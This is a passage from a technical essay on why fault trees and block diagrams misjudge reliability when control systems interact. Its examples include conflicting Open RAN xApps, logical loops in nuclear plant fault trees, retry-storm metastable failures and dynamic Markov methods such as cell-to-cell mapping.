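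Training explains part of this. Each xApp was trained in a network that divided the other resource equally, so neither had been trained with the xApp it worked alongside in service. But two programmers who wrote their rules separately could make the same mistake. The simulation didn't include a hand-written pair for comparison, so it can't show how much of the 16% is due to learning.

Cinemre and colleagues' xApps shared a goal, and the loss appeared once they ran at the same time. This qualifies the PACIFISTA researchers' conclusion that xApps with similar goals tend to conflict little. Their study included three learned xApps with a shared goal, which had similar effects on service, with a distance of at most 0.14 between the two that controlled the slices. However, that comparison used recordings of each xApp running alone.

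### What a fault tree would record

A fault tree for Sultana and colleagues' testbed would have basic events such as "radio down", "base station software down", "controller down" and "xApp 1 down". The paper reports none of these in the ten runs without mitigation. Without a basic event, the tree's top event cannot occur, so the calculated availability for those minutes is 100%.

Sultana and colleagues measured instability rather than failure, because they set no minimum speed. If the operator had promised the phone in slice B at least 12 Mbps at all times, each dip to 10 Mbps would have been a failure.

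Fault-tree analysts call it a "command fault" when a part works properly but receives a wrong signal, and they trace the signal back to its source. Here the trace ends at two xApps that both followed their rules. The defect is the decision to install them together, which is not a part and has no failure rate. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which arise without a malfunction, and the analysis method STPA starts from unsafe control actions instead of broken parts.

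The tree would also normally treat "xApp 2 down" as a step towards failure, but a crash of xApp 2 would have ended the swings, just as rejecting its orders did. Engineers call a structure function coherent if a broken part can never improve the system, and the usual minimal cut set method assumes coherence. Analysts can represent exceptions with NOT gates, but only if they know about the conflict beforehand.

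### Can "conflict" be a basic event?

An engineer can add the missing event, "xApps 1 and 2 conflict", to the fault tree under an OR gate, much as analysts add common causes. This works for finding weak points. The new event is a minimal cut set by itself, so the tree correctly shows that spare servers will not prevent the failure. To calculate how often the network fails, the engineer also needs the event's probability.

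In Sultana and colleagues' case, this probability can be calculated. Their two rules disagree whenever the slices have unequal numbers of phones. If each phone is equally likely to be in either slice, this happens about 75% of the time with 10 phones and 92% of the time with 100. But when 100 phones split 51 to 49, the xApps disagree about only 0.5% of the blocks, which no user is likely to notice. The event would occur nearly all the time, and its probability would be almost useless for predicting failures.

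The engineer should therefore define the event by its harm, such as a conflict that pushes a phone below 12 Mbps. Its probability then depends on how much data people want, where they are, how they move and when the xApps act. Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that when two xApps act once a second, the latest setting applies until the next one arrives. If one xApp always acts 200 milliseconds after the other, its setting applies for 800 milliseconds of every second. Restarting either xApp could change the 200-millisecond gap, and with it the probability of the event, even though neither program has changed.

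An engineer could still estimate the probability by running the xApps together under realistic traffic, but data from such tests are scarce. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors rarely test their xApps together, and that trying new combinations on a live network could harm service in unpredictable ways. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* adds that most xApps are not open source and that even a test with several of them may never trigger the rarer conflicts. Wadud and colleagues therefore generate artificial conflict data, which are useful for training a detector, but the programmer chooses how often conflicts occur in them. The number of combinations is another obstacle. The survey by Wadud and colleagues cites controllers designed for potentially hundreds of xApps, and 100 xApps form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Updating one xApp also casts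 doubt on the existing data for every group that includes it.

Tests of single xApps are much easier to get, and for some direct conflicts they are enough. Only one value of a shared setting can be in force at a time, so the joint behaviour is roughly a mixture of the two separate behaviours. Brach del Prever and colleagues gave each xApp i the weight

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / (1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂),

where τ is the time between its orders. An xApp that acts every 2 seconds gets a weight of 5/6 against one that acts every 10. Across three combinations of timings, the predicted distribution of throughput was within 0.17 of the measured one on the 0-to-1 scale. For the number of blocks, the error reached 0.45 in the case with these weights. The energy-saving xApp makes sure that users get the capacity they ask for and changes the setting in small steps, so it seldom got down to the low values it had reached alone.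 The researchers warn that the method may become less accurate when xApps react strongly to each other.

When xApps control different settings, separate tests may reveal nothing about the interaction. Fang and colleagues proved this by writing the next state of the network as a sum:

next state = f₀ + f_A + f_B + f_AB + noise.

Here f₀ is the outcome when both settings follow their default rules, f_A and f_B are the effects of each xApp alone, and f_AB is the extra effect of running both. By definition, f_AB is zero whenever either xApp is absent, so no number of separate tests can measure it. Suppose a cell delivers 10 Mbps by default, 12 with xApp A alone and 13 with xApp B alone. With both, it might deliver 15 or 8, and the separate tests would give the same results either way.

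In one simulation, Fang and colleagues trained two xApps by reinforcement learning, one to assign phones to base stations and the other to set the stations' power. Each kept to a total power limit when it ran alone, but together they could exceed it. This happened in roughly 8 to 10% of cases under randomly chosen conditions. That rate cannot serve as a failure probability in a fault tree, because the researchers had adjusted the experiment so that random conditions would produce conflicts about 10% of the time. Their contribution is a search for dangerous conditions, and 93% of its ten top-ranked candidates caused violations in the simulator. The search can help an engineer prevent the conflict, but it does not measure how often those conditions occur in service.

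So the reply works for listing the events but mostly not for calculating their probabilities. An operator who runs a few fixed xApps and knows the traffic well could measure a usable probability. For a changing set of xApps from many vendors, the probability would be a guess, but the calculation would use it in the same way as a measured server failure rate.

### What detection and priority rules can settle

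Sultana and colleagues' remedy was a priority rule. The controller checked every order for another active order on the same slice, and when it found one, it rejected xApp 2's. This stopped the alternation. But in this test the rule had the same effect as uninstalling xApp 2, because xApp 2's orders were rejected whenever they differed from the other xApp's. The rule therefore made the network stable by sacrificing one of the operator's two goals.

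Giving up a goal may be the right choice, but the rule can't establish that. Sharma and colleagues object that there is no guidance on how to choose a fixed order of priority, especially when goals change over time. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) argue in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* that no fixed order or compromise between energy saving and coverage is adequate, because the best transmit power depends on the state of the network and how much the operator values energy.

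A controller can detect direct conflicts by comparing lists of the parameters that xApps control, but detecting the other types requires knowledge of how settings affect service. In Fang and colleagues' power-limit example, the xApps never changed the same setting, so a check for shared settings would have missed the conflict.

A conflict that the controller detects may not need a response. If one xApp requests 1 decibel more power and another requests 1 decibel less, the requests cancel out. Wadud and colleagues built a filter that predicts the weakest signal after such a pair of requests, with a margin based on its past errors, and compares it with a required minimum. The filter lets the requests through if even the pessimistic estimate meets the minimum, intervenes if even the optimistic estimate falls below it, and otherwise waits a limited time for new measurements. In a simulation with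 13 base stations, it reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%.

PACIFISTA selects which xApps to admit before they are installed. It gives each pair a severity score between 0 and 1, then goes through the xApps in order of priority, admitting each one only if none of its scores with those already admitted exceeds the operator's tolerance. For example, if the operator ranks the five random xApps from first to fifth and uses their scores for the fast-data slice, a tolerance of 0.3 admits two of them and a tolerance of 0.4 admits four. The operator can't tell from the scores which tolerance is acceptable to customers.

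Cinemre and colleagues trained a scheduler to decide which xApps should be active. When it could choose only between their two learned xApps, it beat running both without coordination but did worse than running one alone. When it could also simply divide power or blocks equally, it did better than either xApp alone. Coordination can therefore more than make up for the performance lost to conflict, at least in a simulation with two xApps and one goal.

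An arbiter is also a new component that can make bad choices without breaking down. Some arbiters test each proposed action on a digital twin, a computer model of the network, and choose the one with the best predicted result. Almohammedi and colleagues simulated a twin that had drifted 10 decibels away from the real network. An arbiter that relied on it fell short of the best achievable result by 11.19 on their scale of combined throughput and energy use. The shortfall was 0.55 for an arbiter that compared the twin's predictions with live measurements and returned to the best action seen so far when they diverged. Such checks after the fact are still uncommon, and a survey by Wadud, Sinha and colleagues found significant gaps in research on verifying that the controller's resolution has actually ended a conflict.

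## What is lost when a feedback loop is put into a fault tree?

The two xApps in Sultana and colleagues' test contradicted each other, but neither reacted to the effects of its own commands. Most controllers do react to those effects, which makes the state of the system depend on itself. The second of the five assumptions rules this out, because a structure function cannot contain loops. Nuclear engineers found loops in their fault trees decades ago and worked out how to remove them.

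### Circular logic

Suppose a power supply needs cooling water, and the water pump needs power. Each also has a backup in case the other fails. With + for "or" and · for "and", the two failures are

power lost: P = a + b·W

water lost: W = c + d·P.

Here a means that the power supply itself has broken, b that its backup cooling is down, c that the pump has broken, and d that the pump's backup power is down. Putting the second equation into the first gives

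P = a + b·c + b·d·P.

P is now on both sides, so a gate in the fault tree is one of its own inputs. Analysts call this circular logic, or a logical loop, and often don't notice it until they join the trees of separate systems. *Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* (2013), a paper on the risk assessment of the AP1000 reactor, gives cooling water and compressed air as a typical pair, and diesel generators and ventilation as another. The AP1000 analysts created or changed about seventy links between support systems to remove the loops. Jung, Yang and Ha, in *Logical Loop Breaking Method in Fault Tree Analysis*, counted 2,650 loops in the fault tree of one Korean plant.

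Any such loop that uses only "and" and "or" reduces to X = a + b·X. If a is true, the system has failed, and if a and b are both false, it works. But if only b is true, the equation becomes X = X, which both "failed" and "working" satisfy. Jung and colleagues argue that a cut set must be enough to cause the failure, and that b alone doesn't determine whether the system has failed. They therefore drop the second term, which leaves X = a. In the example, this gives P = a + b·c, so the power fails if its own equipment breaks, or if the pump breaks while the backup cooling is down. The deleted term, b·d·P, described a power failure caused by a water failure that the same power failure had caused.

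Analysts can cut a loop by hand or with an algorithm. Yang, Han and Jin, in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*, compared the two on a simplified model of a Canadian-type reactor with five loops. The normal power supply fails if it loses both its service water and the backup for that water. The hand-cut tree produced cut sets in which losing the backup was enough to fail the power supply, even though the service water was still working. The algorithm's cut sets also included failure of the compressed-air system, on which the service water depends. Leaving out a necessary event makes a combination look more likely than it is. The hand cut also overstated the importance of the backup and understated that of the power supply's own hardware. Jung and Han (2005), in *Development of an analytical method to break logical loops at the system level*, warn that inconsistent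 cuts by hand could be a major source of uncertainty in fault tree analysis.

Even an algorithm must be given the system's initial condition. Lim, Han and Yang, in *Characteristics of a Circular Logic and Its Treatment*, point out that fault trees leave this condition unstated, and they give two examples with an emergency diesel generator. The first generator is on standby. Its control system draws power from a battery or from a switchboard that the generator feeds, so if the battery is flat, the generator never starts. The second generator is already running and powers the ventilation of its own room, but it was able to start without ventilation. Both loops have the form X = a + b·X, but the right answer is X = a + b for the first generator and X = a for the second.

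Repairs cause a deeper problem. Porotsky (2016), in *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops*, works through a pair of equations with the same structure as the power and water example. Suppose the power supply breaks, and then both backups go down, so the pump stops. A crew repairs the power supply, but it still can't run because it needs cooling from the pump, which has no power. If the power supply had not broken before the backups went down, power and water would have kept each other going. The parts end up in the same condition in both histories (supply and pump sound, both backups down), but the system is down in the first and up in the second. Assumption 2 requires a fixed rule that maps the states of the parts to the state of the system, and no such rule can exist here.

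Porotsky proves that deleting the loop gives the right answer if nobody repairs the parts and the tree has only AND and OR gates. Montrone, Hofig and Zeller (2021) object in a Siemens patent application, *Computer-implemented Method And Device For Resolving Closed Loops*, that deletion can make the result too optimistic. Their objection fails under Porotsky's conditions but is correct when parts are repaired, because under X = a the power counts as restored as soon as the crew has finished. Operators repair the parts of a mobile network, so the proof seldom applies to mobile networks.

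### Support loops and control loops

Power and cooling support each other in a loop, and each either provides its service or doesn't. In a control loop, the amounts matter. Montrone and colleagues also apply their method to control loops. Their algorithm sets the input that closes the loop to "failed", simplifies the gates, and then sets the input to "not failed". The algorithm is fast because the work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

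For a thermostat, a broken loop leaves something like

wrong temperature = sensor broken + controller broken + heater broken.

This tree is correct and useful because it lists the part failures that matter and shows that any one of them is enough. But the tree is the same whether the thermostat gets fresh readings and the temperature settles, or it gets late readings and the temperature swings ever more widely. The tree also omits the sign of the correction. A controller that adds 1.2 times the error instead of subtracting it multiplies the error by 2.2 at every step. An analyst could add "sensor wired backwards" to the tree as a basic event, but could not use the tree to work out whether a correctly wired loop is stable.

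True-or-false logic is particularly bad at representing corrective feedback. In a support loop, failure leads to more failure, and the equation has two solutions at worst. A thermostat, however, responds to a room that is too hot by cooling it. If H means "the room is too hot", the logical equation is H = not H, which has no solution. There is no contradiction in a real room because its temperature passes through intermediate values and takes time to change, but a fault tree represents neither intermediate values nor time.

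Richer fault trees recover part of what is lost. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) models feedback loops using functional dependencies, gates in which one failure triggers others. This lets a fault travel around the loop without making the tree circular. However, the tree still doesn't represent the size of an error, such as two degrees, which the next controller might shrink or enlarge.

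### Two controllers that are stable alone

Imagine two rooms joined by an open doorway, each with its own thermostat and a unit that can heat and cool. Let x1 and x2 be the amounts by which the units' outputs differ from the levels at which both rooms would have the right temperature. A share c of each unit's effect reaches the other room, so the first room is x1 + c·x2 degrees off and the second x2 + c·x1. Once per step, each controller corrects its own unit by k times the error in its own room:

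x1' = x1 − k(x1 + c·x2)

x2' = x2 − k(x2 + c·x1),

where the prime marks the value at the next step. Take k = 1.2 and c = 0.8.

If the second unit stays fixed at its correct level, the first equation becomes x1' = −0.2·x1. Deviations soon die out, as they did for the single thermostat with fresh readings. The same is true of the second controller when the first unit stays fixed. The factor −0.2 is an eigenvalue, the number by which a pattern of deviations is multiplied at each step. A loop of this kind settles if all its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1.

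When both controllers act, there are two patterns, which adding and subtracting the equations will separate:

x1' + x2' = (1 − k(1 + c))·(x1 + x2) = −1.16·(x1 + x2)

x1' − x2' = (1 − k(1 − c))·(x1 − x2) = 0.76·(x1 − x2).

The difference between the units fades, but their sum changes sign and grows by 16% at each step. If both units start one degree too high, their errors over the next three steps are −1.16, 1.35 and −1.56 degrees, and after ten steps they are 4.4 degrees too high. Real units would reach their maximum output and swing between their limits. The error grows because each controller responds to nearly all of the same excess heat, so together they remove 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.16 times as much as they should. Removing more than twice the excess leaves a larger error in the opposite direction.

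A test of one controller could easily miss this. If only the first unit starts one degree too high, it moves to −0.2 after one step, just as it would alone, but the second unit, which started at the right temperature, moves to −0.96.

The pair is stable if k(1 + c) is less than 2. For k = 1.2, this means that c must be below 2/1.2 − 1, or about 0.67. Now suppose each controller is available 99.9% of the time and the building needs both:

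| Share c | Who acts when | Eigenvalues | Behaviour | Availability from the block diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both at once | −0.20, −0.20 | Settles quickly | 0.998 |
| 0.6 | Both at once | 0.52, −0.92 | Settles slowly | 0.998 |
| 0.8 | Both at once | 0.76, −1.16 | Swings grow | 0.998 |
| 0.8 | In turn | 0.43, 0.09 | Settles quickly | 0.998 |

In the last row, the second controller takes its reading after the first has made its correction, so x1' replaces x1 in the second equation. The gains, the doorway and the equipment are the same as in the row above, so the change in timing alone makes the pair stable. The block diagram gives 0.998 in all four cases because it includes only the two controllers and how often they break down.

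### When an outage outlasts its cause

In the two-room model, the size of a disturbance doesn't affect whether the swings die out or grow, at least until the units reach their limits. Many software systems, however, recover from a small disturbance but not from a large one. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) proposed a common framework for the resulting outages in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In what they call a metastable failure, a brief trigger pushes a service into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control systems, operations research and other fields know such problems well.

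The usual example is a retry storm. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from other programs cuts its capacity to 600. Some requests time out, so the clients resend them, and the load rises to 1,400. When the interference stops, the capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because the overloaded server still answers too late and the clients keep retrying.

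In a fault tree this loop would be

overload = trigger + retries·overload,

where "retries" means that clients repeat unanswered requests. That is how the engineers designed them, so the event is always true. Breaking the loop leaves "overload = trigger", and the calculated outage ends when the trigger does. This is the same error as with the repaired power supply. If the trigger occurs once a year and lasts ten minutes, the tree gives ten minutes of downtime a year. If the retries prolong the outage to four hours, the true figure is 24 times as high.

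Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and found that the most common duration was 4 to 10 hours. One outage at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained over half of the incidents. Undetected bugs and engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configurations, triggered about 45%, and load surges helped trigger about 35%. At Amazon Web Services, at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade were metastable failures. The researchers found their cases by searching public incident reports for signs of self-sustaining overload, so operators can't use the sample to estimate how often to expect such a failure, but it does show that these failures are common among severe outages.

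They also derive a load below which a service always recovers once the trigger has gone:

safe load = normal capacity / (w_L × w_C),

where w_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w_C the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If clients may retry twice, each request can arrive three times. A server with a capacity of 1,000 is then safe below 333 requests per second, provided that the overload doesn't also reduce its capacity. The server with a load of 700 was well above this limit.

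Operators exceed such limits on purpose because staying below them is expensive. In another of the researchers' examples, a database that can handle 300 requests per second supports a service that receives 3,000, because a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache restarts empty, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Its answers arrive too late to refill the cache, so the overload continues after the cache is running again. The fault tree would include the restart as a basic event, with a repair time of perhaps a minute.

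Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace these outages to a defect in how components are combined. They define a metastable fault as a cycle of components in which each one settles if the others behave well, but its corrections can disturb the next. They prove that a metastable failure requires such a cycle. Whether a cycle leads to failure also depends on the order of events, which determines whether the corrections outweigh the disturbances, much as taking turns stabilised the two rooms.

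The main case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where a program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After some servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed their signals, and the manager put them to sleep too. Servers went to sleep faster than they woke up, so by the time the replacements were active, even fewer servers were sharing the load, and the replacements soon missed their signals as well. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered. Because the cluster manager followed hand-written rules, the case is evidence about feedback but not about learning.

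The researchers' remedy changes only the timing. The manager delays each sleep command by more than the time a server needs to wake plus the time it waits for a missing signal. If waking takes 60 seconds and the wait is 10 seconds, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. The researchers prove that this restores the required number of servers, assuming for simplicity that the overload ends as soon as enough servers are active.

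### A Markov chain that shows the effect

Engineers can give a Markov chain states other than "server up" and "server down". A chain with only those two states would miss a retry storm, because the server stays up throughout. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses a continuous-time Markov chain whose state records how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting to be sent again.

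Their example is a server that handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients wait 5 seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the load rose to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. With room for 150 requests in the queue, which looks like spare capacity, the service had still not recovered half an hour later. It did recover with room for only 35, as the Markov chain had predicted. At 10 requests per second, the last request in a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, by which time its client has given up and sent another. In a queue of 35, the longest wait is 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers before they retry.

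Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, give the full model. Let u be the number of requests in the system, v the number waiting for a retry, λ the arrival rate, μ the service rate, τ the timeout and ρ the number of retries. Let r(u) be the chance that a request which joins the queue now will time out, and α = ρ/(ρ + 1). The chain jumps as follows:

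| Event | Change in u | Change in v | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request, answered in time | +1 | 0 | λ(1 − r(u)) |
| New request, will time out | +1 | +1 | λ·r(u) |
| Server finishes a request | −1 | 0 | μ |
| Retry, answered in time | +1 | −1 | α·v(1 − r(u))/τ |
| Retry, will time out again | +1 | 0 | α·v·r(u)/τ |
| Client gives up | 0 | −1 | (1 − α)·v/τ |

The feedback loop comes from r(u), which rises with the queue length u. In the main example, μ is 10 per second and τ is 9 seconds, so the server completes about 90 requests within one timeout. r(u) is less than 1% for a queue of 65, about half for 90 and 98% for 110. A short queue therefore produces hardly any retries and tends to empty, while a long one produces many and tends to stay full. Without retries, only the first and third rows remain and this effect disappears. The queue then drains if λ is below μ and grows if λ is above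 μ, whatever its current length.

Alvaro and colleagues prove that the stuck queue will eventually empty, but the wait can be extremely long. For two servers in a row, they calculated a characteristic time of 10 million seconds, or almost four months. The eigenvalues also show this slow escape, although here they are rates rather than factors per step, as they were for the two rooms. One eigenvalue of such a chain is always 0. A second one very close to 0 means that the system is slow to leave one of its states, and its size is roughly 1 divided by the average time to escape. In the main example, reducing the arrivals from 9.5 to 8 per second moved the second eigenvalue away from 0, and the simulated queue soon emptied.

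Markov models can therefore represent failures caused by feedback. This model does so without including repair rates for broken parts, but it has to be calibrated with data. Its predictions matched the simulation only after the researchers adjusted the arrival rate from 9.5 to 9.43 and the timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds. Isaacs and colleagues add that none of their modelling has much practical value to the people who run a service until a test on the real system confirms it.

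Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that a Markov chain has no memory, whereas systems with metastable failures do. The objection is partly right. The two numbers in the state act as a memory of past load, which is why the chain works at all, but they don't record the order of the requests in the queue. That order can determine whether the storm occurs. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a server that answers original requests before retries can avoid it altogether. An engineer could add the order to the state, but this would make the chain much larger.

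### What a learned controller adds

An engineer can check that k(1 + c) is below 2 because the gain, k, is written in the program. A learned controller's gain is the slope of its trained rule, meaning how much its action changes when its reading changes slightly. This slope is not written in the program, and it can differ from one reading to the next.

Suppose c is 0.6, so the pair is stable for any gain below 1.25. Two identical learned controllers have a slope of 1.0 on 95% of their readings and 1.5 on the other 5%, which occur when a crowd gathers. Their average slope is 1.025, well below the limit. On ordinary days the relevant eigenvalue is 1 − 1.0 × 1.6 = −0.6, and disturbances fade. When a crowd gathers, the eigenvalue becomes 1 − 1.5 × 1.6 = −1.4, and the swings grow by 40% per step while the readings stay in the steep range. The servers, programs and trained parameters are the same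 in both cases.

Engineers can measure the slope at any one reading by nudging the input and watching the output, but they can't test every combination of inputs. A controller with 20 inputs, each tested at only 10 values, has 10²⁰ combinations. If its parameters also change in service, the measurements go out of date.

Hand-written controllers can have unknown gains too. The share c is a property of the network, not the controller, so it may be just as uncertain when both controllers are hand-written. The gain of a hand-written rule can also vary sharply. For example, retries add no load until the timeout passes, and then they can multiply it. None of the sustaining loops that Huang and colleagues list involves a learned controller, so the case that learning makes matters worse so far rests on mathematics, not recorded outages. But a programmer who suspects a retry storm can look up the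 timeout and the number of retries in the code, and can't look up the steepest slope of a trained neural network in the same way.

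## How large is the error for ordinary, non-learning control systems?

A block diagram gave the two coupled thermostats an availability of 0.998 whether their swings died out or grew. That example was invented, so it can't show how far off such figures are for real equipment. Nuclear engineers have studied this more closely. American plants were replacing ageing analog controls with digital ones, and the regulator had no agreed way to estimate how often the new ones would fail. Researchers at Ohio State University reviewed the candidate methods in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Current State of Reliability Modeling Methodologies for Digital Systems* (2006). The controllers in its comparisons follow rules that engineers wrote, so the errors come from feedback and timing, not learning.

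The conventional analysis in these comparisons combines fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with an accident, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees supply the probabilities of the branches. The alternatives are dynamic methods, which track part failures and controlled variables, such as pressure or water level, together over time.

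### Type I and Type II interactions

The researchers distinguish two ways in which failures can depend on each other. Type I interactions occur between the control system and the physical process it controls. For example, a pump stops, the water level falls, and the falling level triggers a valve. The thermostat with late readings is another example.

Type II interactions occur inside the control system, between computers that exchange data or tasks that share a processor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's follow-up report, *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2007), describes one in a reactor power-swing monitor with a master module and a slave module. A software timer kept restarting the slave at random, and each time the master had to reconfigure itself because the slave's data had become invalid. For 30 seconds neither module was monitoring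 the reactor, although nothing in the master had broken.

### Two comparisons

In a 1990 study, Hassan and Aldemir analysed a small pipe break in a boiling water reactor whose usual backup cooling system was unavailable. After the reactor shuts down, its fuel still gives off heat, which adds energy faster than the break releases it, so the water level falls and the pressure rises. A high-pressure spray starts adding water when the level falls to 36 inches below a reference point and stops at 55 inches above it. A relief valve opens at 1,103 pounds per square inch (psi). They counted four outcomes as failures: pressure above 1,110 psi, pressure below 300 psi, a water level more than 60 inches above the reference point, and a water level more than 148 inches below it.

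If the relief valve sticks closed, the system may first reach its upper pressure limit, its upper level limit or its lower level limit, depending on the water level when the valve sticks. Compared with the dynamic method, the conventional analysis overestimated the probability of low pressure by a factor of 3 and that of low level by a factor of 2. The two methods gave close results for high pressure and high level.

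The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2006 report links such overestimates to the conventional method's assumption that a fault spreads through the system instantly. Suppose a valve jams with probability 0.001, and a tank then runs dry half the time and overflows the other half. If an analyst draws one fault tree for each outcome and lists "valve jammed" as a sufficient cause in both, each tree gives 0.001, twice the true probability. The analyst could halve the figure in both trees, but would first have to work out from the physics of the tank that each outcome follows half the time.

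The largest error was in a 1989 study by Aldemir of a controller that keeps the water in a tank between limits. The controller's setpoint, the level it aims for, can drift. Aldemir compared the methods for an on-off controller and for a proportional one, which adds water in proportion to the shortfall. In one on-off case, the conventional estimate of the probability of an eventual overflow was 20 times the dynamic estimate, and a proportional case had a similar error. In other cases the two methods roughly agreed.

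The size of the drift matters as well as its direction. If a controller holds the water 1 metre below the rim and its setpoint drifts up by 20 centimetres, the water settles 80 centimetres below the rim and nothing overflows. A fault tree with the basic event "setpoint drifts upwards" would count this as an overflow.

### Too high, but possibly incomplete

The conventional figures were too high in every comparison of the two approaches that the researchers found. For a safety engineer, an overestimate is better than an underestimate. But the researchers also warn that a fault tree can omit failure mechanisms, which makes the calculated figure too low. The overestimates outweighed any omissions in these comparisons, but they are not guaranteed to do so elsewhere.

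An overestimate can also mislead an engineer about which component to improve or duplicate. The small-break study reported that the conventional analysis can misjudge how much each component contributes to the failure.

However, the evidence is thin. Aldemir wrote or co-wrote both of the studies with the headline numbers and is the first author of the 2006 report. The studies are also old, and the report's researchers found no comparison of the two approaches on a digital control system. They describe another study, which compared a fault tree with a Markov model for a pair of cooling pumps, but they contradict themselves about its results. On one page they say the fault tree is accurate for short periods with negligible common-cause failures, and on another they say it is accurate for long periods with frequent ones. The factors of 2 to 20 are therefore examples of how large the error can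 be, and an engineer could not apply them as a correction to another system.

### When a fault tree should do well

From these studies, the researchers inferred that the conventional approach may give satisfactory results for a digital control system that does none of the following:

- control a process that can fail in several ways, contains logical loops, or takes a long time to get from the fault to the failure;
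- rely on circuits with memory;
- run tasks that compete for its resources;
- anticipate future states of the process.

The list of conditions works better as a set of warning signs than as a strict test. Taken literally, the second condition rules out nearly every digital controller, because any microprocessor has memory. The researchers almost certainly did not mean that, since they also say that fault trees are often adequate for a digital system that only collects data. China Mobile's energy-saving controller shows several of the warning signs: it forecasts traffic, acts on readings that can be almost 15 minutes old, and can fail by switching off either too many cells or too few.

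### One second that changes the failure

In the 2007 report, the researchers based a realistic test case on the digital feedwater controller of an operating pressurised water reactor. The controller supplies water to a steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils it into steam that drives the turbine. The controller should keep the water level within 2 inches of its target.

In the worked example, the turbine has tripped, the reactor has shut down, and the remaining heat is still boiling water. The main computer has failed, so a backup computer controls the flow through a bypass valve. If the valve sticks 43 seconds into the simulation, the steam generator ends up with too little water, but if it sticks at 44 seconds, the generator ends up with too much, because the valve is still adjusting and its position changes during that second. A fault tree would represent both cases as the same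 basic event, "bypass valve stuck".

### Cell-to-cell mapping

To capture this effect, the researchers used a Markov chain whose states include the physical variables as well as the condition of the parts, much as the model of the retry storm included the length of the queue. A technique called cell-to-cell mapping supplies the transition probabilities. It has six steps:

1. Define the failures. In the example these are a level more than 2 feet below the target or more than 2.5 feet above it. The chain cannot leave these two states.
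2. Divide the range of each variable into intervals. The example has four variables: the water level, the accumulated error in the level, a corrected level that anticipates the balance of water and steam, and the valve position. With three intervals each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, called cells. The failure limits must lie on the boundaries between cells, since a cell that contained both safe and failed levels would be ambiguous.
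3. List the conditions of the parts. The backup computer can be working, without sensor readings, or down. These differences matter only while the valve's controller is communicating normally. The valve and its controller can also be frozen, stuck, without a signal, or receiving arbitrary commands, which makes seven combinations in all.
4. Choose sample points throughout a cell, use the physical equations to calculate where each one will be after one time step, and count how many land in each cell. The fractions are the probabilities g.
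5. Use the failure rates to calculate the probabilities h that the parts change condition during the step.
6. Multiply the two, and add up all the ways of reaching each state.

In symbols, let j be the cell and n the condition of the parts, with primes for their values before the step:

q(n, j | n′, j′) = g(j | j′, n′) × h(n | n′, j′→j)

p(n, j) at the next step = Σ q(n, j | n′, j′) × p(n′, j′), summed over all n′ and j′.

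Suppose 9 of 27 sample points move up one cell in a second, and the valve has a one-in-a-million chance of sticking in that second. The probability that both happen is 1/3 × 0.000001, or about 0.00000033. Repeating the last step gives the probability of each failure at any later time. The term h may also depend on the cells, for example if a valve sticks more often at high temperatures. The chain can therefore represent how the parts and the process affect each other.

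The method is approximate because it treats all values within a cell as equally likely and assumes that parts fail only at the end of a step. The cell size also has to suit the length of the step. If the step is too short, no sample point will leave its cell, and the water level in the model will never change.

### How the number of states grows

The example has 7 × 81 + 2 = 569 states, so its table of transition probabilities has about 324,000 entries. The researchers had to recalculate the table for every step because the reactor's heat output kept falling.

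All this was for one computer and one valve with its controller. The complete feedwater controller has 14 components, including five sets of sensors, three valves and pumps, four smaller controllers and two computers. Their conditions can combine in

3⁵ × 2³ × 7³ × 6 × 5² = 100,018,800

ways. By treating each valve or pump and its controller as one component, and sensor faults as faults of the computers, the researchers reduced this to 8³ × 6 × 5² = 76,800. Even with only 81 cells, that would make 6.2 million states. Precision is expensive too, since ten intervals per variable instead of three would raise the number of cells from 81 to 10,000. A controller that learned in service would add its own parameters to the list of variables.

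The researchers also traced sequences of events in the two-part example. After one second there were 243 possible histories, and after ten seconds about 9.4 million, of which 1.3 million had ended in failure. The histories differ in probability, so these counts don't mean that the controller fails 14% of the time. Ignoring the exact times left 64 different sequences of part failures. Four never led to a system failure within the ten seconds, 20 could only end with too little water, and 40 could end with either too little or too much, depending on the timing. A dynamic fault tree that records the order of failures would still not separate the two outcomes in those 40.

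A fault tree is still enough for a less detailed question. Both dynamic methods in the 2007 report showed that a failure of any part in the example could push the water level out of limits, so a tree with the top event "level out of limits" and an OR gate would list the right causes. Timing matters when the two ways of leaving the limits have different consequences, as in a mobile network, where switching off too many cells drops calls and switching off too few wastes electricity.

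### The dynamic flowgraph method

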